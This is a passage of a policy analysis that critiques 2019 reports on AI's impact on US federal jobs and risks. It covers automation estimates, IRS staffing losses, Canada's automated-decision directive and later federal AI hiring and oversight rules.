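Frey and Osborne's best-known result was that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation. Researchers at the University of Mannheim reworked the study and estimated 9 percent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated 14 percent, with another 32 percent of jobs facing a risk between 50 and 70 percent. Both later studies used survey data on individual workers, because two people with the same job title may do different work. An accountant who mostly advises clients is harder to replace than one who mostly checks entries.

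Osborne and Frey replied that such differences are too small to explain a gap between 14 and 47 percent. They argued that taxi drivers do much the same work everywhere, and that employers will simplify tasks to suit a useful machine, just as farms with different soils all adopted the tractor. They also objected that the Mannheim study used workers' sex, education and income to predict automation, so that a taxi driver with a doctorate would seem safer from self-driving cars than one without. This is a good objection to the 9 percent estimate, but it doesn't apply to the OECD study, which left out such characteristics.

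Osborne and Frey's other main defence was that their model was more accurate than the OECD's. When they hid some of the 70 expert-judged occupations from it, it predicted the experts' answers better than the OECD's model did. But this test only measures how well the model imitates the experts, not whether the experts were right about what machines would do. Osborne and Frey themselves gave an example where they thought the experts were wrong. The experts had called waiters non-automatable, but the algorithm classified them as automatable. The researchers considered the algorithm "proven right" when a restaurant chain without waiters opened in 2016, though one chain is weak evidence about the whole occupation.

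The government classifies jobs by common rules, so differences between people with the same title may matter less for federal jobs than usual, but differences between the tasks within one person's job still matter. A high score reflects confidence that machines could do the whole job, so it is a poor guide to where AI would only change the work. For example, the method would leave out a doctor who used AI every day in a job that no machine could take over.

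The scores also have no firm timetable. Osborne and Frey wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and covered an unspecified number of years, although Frey later described it in the New Statesman as the "most methodologically solid prediction out there". The critique *Behind the headline number* gives the study's horizon as 10 to 20 years. The workforce paper labelled the result "near-term impact", but nothing in its method supports that label.

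### "Transform" or "eliminate"

The two organisations said the 130,000 employees worked where leaders had an "opportunity to transform" their agencies' work. They added that nobody could predict what share of the occupations AI would actually affect. They worded their table less cautiously, heading one column "total employees affected".

Stier went further in Axios, writing that over the coming decade AI would probably "eliminate work, and in some cases entire jobs" now done by these employees. This didn't contradict the workforce paper, which also said that jobs made up mainly of automatable tasks would probably disappear. His wording is arguably closer to what the Oxford scores measure, but he added the ten-year deadline. A federal manager could reasonably have read the paper as a case for new software and the article as a warning of job losses.

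Federal Times stressed that "impacted" did not necessarily mean a job would disappear, since software could take over only the dull parts. It also reported that employees in their 50s were the most likely to be affected and those in their 20s the least. The paper's chart does not support this, because it shows the number of affected employees in each age group, not the share of the group they made up. The federal government employs few people under 30, so they would be a small part of almost any total.

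### Federal jobs since the estimate

Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, studied federal employment records from 2019 to 2024. They used AI exposure scores, which measure how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do, whether or not people in that occupation use AI. When an agency's exposure rose by one standard deviation in a quarter, its share of routine jobs fell by about 1.4 percentage points and its share of expert jobs rose by 1.5. They concluded that agencies were changing the kinds of jobs they had rather than simply losing staff.

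This looks like early support for the forecast, but it cannot show an effect of AI, as Pieroni and Rossello Roig acknowledge. They calculated each agency's exposure as:

A = Σ w_o · a_o

Here *w_o* is the share of the agency's staff in occupation *o*, and *a_o* is that occupation's exposure score. The scores are fixed, so an agency's exposure changes only when its mix of staff does. An agency with 50 labourers (score 0.2) and 50 lawyers (score 0.8) has an exposure of 0.5. If it replaces ten labourers with lawyers, its exposure rises to 0.56 and its routine share falls, even if nobody at the agency has ever used AI.

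The shift away from routine work also began long before modern AI. The workforce paper reports that clerical staff fell from 19 percent of full-time federal employees in 1985 to 4.3 percent in 2017, as desktop computers and other technology automated many of their tasks.

The IBM Center returned to the subject with a study of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Resh (2025), in *GenAI and the Future of Government Work*, had the language model GPT-4 score 371 federal occupations from 1 to 5 on three questions: how far AI could support the worker, change how the work is done, or replace the worker. The average scores were:

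| Type of job | Support | Change | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 3.46 | 3.13 | 2.66 |
| Trades and labour | 3.18 | 2.77 | 2.5 |

Resh concluded that AI would mostly help federal employees, and that clerical jobs such as data entry were the most exposed to replacement. This fits the first prediction in the 2019 report but casts doubt on parts of the estimate of 130,000. Stier had listed paralegals among the jobs at risk, while Resh cited them as workers AI could support.

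These scores are a language model's estimates and do not measure what happened in any agency. Resh's summary also overstates the white-collar scores for support and change, describing them as "generally above 3.5" when both averages are lower. The study did not assess AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks on their own, so its replacement scores probably understate what AI can do now.

The federal workforce shrank by 12 percent between September 2024 and January 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service, but the causes had little to do with the forecast. Following presidential directives, agencies paid people to leave, laid off staff, dismissed employees in trial periods and restricted hiring, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

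Some occupations in the 2019 estimate shrank far more than the average. The number of food inspectors, for example, fell by over half. The Partnership gives no specific reason, but a fall that steep may partly reflect a change in how agencies classify inspectors.

The evidence is better for tax staff. About 33 percent of revenue agents, who audit taxpayers, and 32 percent of tax examiners, who process returns, left the IRS between January 2025 and January 2026, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for taxes. Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* gives the numbers as 3,864 agents and 5,001 examiners. Together, these figures imply that the IRS had about 27,000 people in the two occupations before the cuts and around 18,000 after the departures. If Stier's 20,000 covered the same occupations, their number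 had grown by roughly a third between 2017 and the cuts.

The IRS also struggled to do without the people who left. TIGTA reported growing backlogs of amended returns and letters from taxpayers. The agency invited back 1,262 employees who had accepted resignation offers, and 422 returned. It also moved 1,173 employees from other units into taxpayer services without their consent, more than half of them from senior grades, for work such as answering calls. The agency would hardly have needed these measures if AI had already taken over the departed employees' work.

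The cuts make the forecast harder to test, because a lower headcount in 2029 could reflect AI, the departures of 2025 or later hiring decisions. A better test would compare the staffing and output of similar offices that did and did not adopt AI.

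## What the reports recommended, how they were received and what government did

The workforce paper's three predictions led to seven recommendations, nearly all about people rather than software. The Partnership for Public Service and IBM Center for The Business of Government addressed them as follows:

| Addressee | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| OMB | Put AI into the cross-agency priority goals, a set of government-wide targets, and track the results |
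| OMB and Congress | Provide enough money for training in AI, digital skills and data analysis |
| OMB and GSA | Set up an AI talent team that can easily hire specialists from companies for limited periods |
| OPM | Consider creating an occupational series for AI |
| Agency leaders | Tell employees "early and often" how AI may change their work, and learn from agencies that already use it |
| Agencies | Train employees in listening, negotiation and other skills for dealing with the public |
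| Recruiters and hiring managers | Test job applicants for the same skills |

The talent team was modeled on the US Digital Service, a White House group of technologists who help agencies with their systems. None of the recommendations included a cost estimate or a deadline. The advice on customer service assumed that agencies would keep the employees whose time AI frees, but the paper gave no argument for this.

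### Five risks and their remedies

The risk paper covers bias, security, transparency, employees' knowledge, and the government's budgeting and purchasing rules. The Partnership for Public Service and the IBM Center traced bias mainly to poor or incomplete data. They gave the example of a Toronto company that built software to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech. The company had trained the software only on native English speakers from Ontario, so it treated other people's pronunciation as a sign of illness.

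They proposed staff who understand data and can question the results, along with a standard framework for assessing bias. The framework is probably more useful. A reviewer who looks at one patient at a time could easily mistake a false alarm for a correct diagnosis, but comparing error rates between native and non-native speakers would expose the problem. The workforce paper's proposal on hiring needed the same check. The paper suggested that OMB promote AI for searching job applicants' resumes, and a few pages later warned that such a system could learn to mark down women.

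The two organisations were concerned that attackers could corrupt the data an AI system learns from or extract personal details from it. They suggested that agencies assign people to watch for attacks and have their own employees try to break in. These measures were only a start, since a science of measuring AI security did not yet exist, according to Jason Matheny of Georgetown University, whom they interviewed.

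Their case for transparency is based on a dispute in Houston. Between 2011 and 2015 the city's school district used a private company's algorithm to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to decide whose contracts to end. The teachers' union sued because teachers could not find out how the algorithm had scored them. Court filings alleged that dozens of teachers had lost their jobs because of the evaluations, yet the company would not share its formula. The district agreed to stop using the system.

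The two organisations pointed to research on "explainable AI", which tries to make complex models easier to interpret. Such research would have done little for the Houston teachers, because the company kept its formula secret. A contract that required disclosure would have helped them more. The paper's other example, a US law from the 1970s, fits better. It requires lenders who refuse someone credit to give the reasons in writing within 30 days, however they reached the decision.

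To address employees' lack of knowledge, the two organisations recommended ongoing training, starting with the meaning of common AI terms. Purchasing was a problem partly because most agencies start budgeting two years ahead and usually buy finished products, while an AI system may keep changing after purchase. The organisations recommended small trials before a full purchase and contracts that release money in stages. Agencies could do both under existing rules.

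### The Canadian example

The risk paper has one full case study, which covers purchasing, training and rules in Canada. The country's chief technology officer, Marc Brouillard, took part in the research.

In September 2018 Canada published a list of more than 70 approved AI suppliers. To qualify, a company had to have delivered a successful AI product or service and had to describe how it handled ethical questions. The two organisations concluded from this that US agencies should be able to buy "tested and trusted AI products". But Canada had vetted the companies, not each product, so a department could still buy something unsuitable from a supplier with a good record.

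The Canada School of Public Service started a Digital Academy with a pilot group in January 2019. It planned to extend courses in data analysis, automation and AI to all public employees. Brouillard said that working alongside AI without understanding it could cause "stress and angst".

The rules are the most developed part of the case. A department that automates decisions about people or businesses must first place the system in one of four levels, according to the harm it could do. The requirements at the two ends, from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, are:

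| | Level I | Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| Likely effects | Reversible and brief | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Outside review | None | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | A person must decide |
| Explanation | A general one, published for common results | An individual one with every refusal |
| Notice that a system is involved | None | Plain-language notice, plus a published description of the system |
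| Staff training | None | Repeated courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval | None | Treasury Board |

Brouillard's example of a low-level decision was whether to give veterans medical care they clearly need, such as treatment for a gunner with bad hearing. The example holds if the software can only approve claims. If it can also refuse them, a veteran could go without care until someone corrects the mistake, so "reversible and brief" would be too optimistic a description.

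Departments determine their level using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the safeguard points deducts 15 percent from its risk score. Each level covers about a quarter of the scale.

A system with 90 risk points has 53 percent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, where the head of the department must approve it. If it also earns 60 points for safeguards, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, which puts it at Level II, where it doesn't need that approval. Rewarding safeguards makes sense. It is harder to defend the instruction that a department must choose the option with the lowest score when it doesn't know the answer to a question, because a department that knows less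 about its system's risks can then get a lower risk score.

The directive is still in force. It took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems developed or bought after April 2020, according to the page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* on GCWiki, the Canadian government's wiki. Officials planned to publish the results of a fourth review in late spring 2025. The October 2025 questionnaire keeps the four levels but cites clause numbers that don't match the 2023 text, so the government has almost certainly amended the directive since.

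About 97 federal institutions must comply with Canada's directive on automated decisions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt. The risk paper described defence, national security and law enforcement programmes as exempt, but the current guide is stricter. The defence department must comply, though the armed forces need not. Opening an investigation into someone's conduct counts as a decision under the directive. National security systems are formally exempt, but under the guide departments should still follow as many of the rules as they safely can.

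Canada is now pushing AI harder. In September 2026 it announced Digital Transformation Canada, which will combine federal technology functions and give purchasing a bigger role in modernisation, according to Kervin's *Ottawa puts federal tech delivery under one roof* (2026). *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026) noted that the new body will take over some functions of the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees the directive. In November the government set aside $1 billion for AI in departments and services while on course to cut the public service by 10 percent by 2029, according to Pringle's *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (2026). The directive will matter more as departments automate more decisions with fewer staff to review them.

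### Is delay the greater risk?

The risk paper urged agencies to deal with these problems while continuing to adopt AI. Joshua Marcuse, who ran the Defense Department's innovation board, said that "the risks of going too slowly" are usually greater than those of a few failed projects.

Delay should be compared with the harm a faulty system can do once it is in use, rather than with the money an agency wastes on a failed project. In Houston, the system was used for years and harmed teachers who could not challenge it. The Alzheimer's software was likewise most dangerous if clinics adopted it without noticing the fault. The paper gives no example of an agency that hurt people by waiting. It warns only in general terms that agencies without AI will struggle with increasingly complex problems.

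Later experience abroad also counts against a general rule favouring speed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cites highly publicised failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious financial and psychological hardship. The Dutch failure contributed to the fall of that country's government.

Marcuse's view is much stronger for work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would have gained little by waiting to autocode injury accounts, since its staff could check a sample and fix the errors. The two organisations' case study of the Bureau is a better guide to how quickly to adopt AI than the quotation in their introduction. Canada's levels allow for differences in risk by letting a department move quickly on minor decisions but requiring it to go slowly on any that could ruin somebody's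 life.

### Press coverage and Congress

The workforce paper got some attention in the federal trade press, but little of it was independent scrutiny. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's web page for the paper, *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Work of Government*, lists five items: articles in Federal Computer Week, Federal Times and FEDWeek, a television interview on GovernmentMatters and a radio interview on Federal News Network.

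The publishers wrote the Federal Computer Week article themselves. It lists three people from IBM and two from the Partnership as "other contributors" and repeats the paper's recommendations almost word for word. Stier's Axios article was also promotion by a publisher. Federal Times did its own reporting, though it misread the chart of employees' ages. FEDWeek's headline, "Report Cites Potential Benefits of AI in Federal Workplace", suggests that its article was a summary. Broadcast interviews mostly give guests a chance to present their own case, though interviewers can ask hard questions.

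The list includes no critical reviews or academic work, although a publisher has little reason to publicize criticism of its own reports. Yusti, Sokolova and colleagues announced the risk paper in *AI Can Enable Government to Meet Future Challenges While Addressing Risks Responsibly*, another piece by IBM and Partnership staff.

The workforce paper's proposal for an AI job series closely matches a later law, but this is weak evidence that the reports influenced Congress. The two organisations were endorsing an existing idea, and presented the proposal as "in line with" the AI in Government Act of 2018, a bill already before Congress.

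Senator Brian Schatz introduced a new version of the bill in May 2019, three months after the workforce paper came out. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs reported on that version in *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), which cites Deloitte, Accenture and Harvard's Kennedy School but not the Partnership or the IBM Center. Like the first report, it gives Deloitte's figure of up to $41.1 billion in savings but omits that the figure assumes high investment.

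An adviser to Schatz attended roundtables for both 2019 papers, and a science fellow in the office of Senator Gary Peters, who helped to amend the bill in committee, attended one for the risk paper. Ideas may have passed in either direction at those meetings, but the dates make it more likely that the bill shaped the recommendation than the reverse.

### What happened to the recommendations

Congress enacted a version of the bill in December 2020 in a large spending package. The committee's version required OPM to create an AI job series or update an existing one, estimate how many people the government employed in AI, and forecast how many it would need. It also required OMB to issue rules on agencies' use of AI. GSA had already set up an AI Center of Excellence in October 2019 in response to the bill.

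More than three years later, agencies were still hiring AI specialists into older job categories. To speed up hiring, OPM let them skip the usual ranking of candidates for AI posts in six existing job series, including computer scientist, data scientist and operations researcher, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). Keeping the existing series may have been the better choice, because the White House was also recruiting lawyers, economists and product managers for AI work, and they would not fit easily into one category. A separate series would, however, make AI staff easier to count, which the Senate committee wanted because no official figures existed.

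The call for training money has had modest results. The AI Training Act became law in 2022, and by 2024 OMB, GSA and OPM were offering courses in general AI knowledge, leadership, purchasing, technical skills and hiring. In the fiscal 2025 budget, the president requested $5 million for GSA's AI training, a little over $2 per federal civilian employee, though other agencies could also pay for training. Brookings found GSA's courses valuable but wrote that busy employees had little incentive to take them.

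The government came closer to creating the proposed talent team, although it spread the work across several programmes. In October 2023 President Biden ordered an AI hiring drive. Agencies recruited more than 150 people in five months and planned to add over 500 more by the end of fiscal 2025, according to the Executive Office of the President. Agencies could hire temporary staff for up to four years, much as the workforce paper had recommended.

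The second Trump administration then reversed part of this. It renamed the US Digital Service, which the paper had used as its model, the US DOGE Service, after its cost-cutting drive, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). It also closed 18F, another in-house technology team. Many of the new AI specialists were still in their trial periods when the job cuts began in early 2025, which made them easier to dismiss, but Brookings could not establish how many left. Between the start of 2025 and Brookings's April 2026 study, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

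The administration has since announced the US Tech Force, which brings technologists, mostly from industry, into government for two years. This is the closest the government has come to the 2019 proposal. Brookings warned that such programmes also need permanent technical staff, who know how an agency works and stay when the temporary staff leave. It also raised possible conflicts of interest among people who move directly between companies and government, which the workforce paper did not mention.

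Agency leaders have had a harder time following the advice to talk to employees early. Brookings suggested that DOGE may have made staff more reluctant to adopt tools that could take over their routine work by openly linking AI to job cuts. The advice on customer service has a little support. In a survey of more than 13,000 airline passengers, opinions of airport security had improved because officers communicated better, not because of facial recognition, although the technology may have given officers more time for passengers.

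OMB has relied on rules and public inventories more than on the performance goals the paper proposed. Agencies listed 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Part of the increase reflects real growth in use, but OMB also clarified what to report, and some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a stated status were still pilots or had not yet been deployed.

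President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, but his OMB kept the inventories, the chief AI officer in each agency and many of the purchasing reforms. Transparency, one of the risk paper's concerns, is now an official requirement for "high-impact" uses. Agencies must report on testing before launch, assessments of likely effects, monitoring and ways to appeal. Brookings found that they had left out some of this information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025.

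The US test is also narrower than Canada's. A use counts as high-impact only if the AI's output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action, whereas Canada's directive also covers systems that only give an official a score or summary. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies removed the higher-risk label from 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That can be formally true even where officials nearly always follow the software's advice.

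*Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Roisman and colleagues, 2025) reported that staffing, money and openness were still the main concerns when Georgetown University brought together people from government, industry and research in December 2024. Buying AI is somewhat easier than in 2019. GSA now negotiates software prices for the whole government, and officials are speeding up security approval for cloud services. But agencies still start budgeting a year and a half before the money arrives. The Technology Modernization Fund has backed more than 60 projects outside that cycle. Agencies generally have to repay the fund, and Brookings noted that uncertainty about the terms may discourage some from applying.
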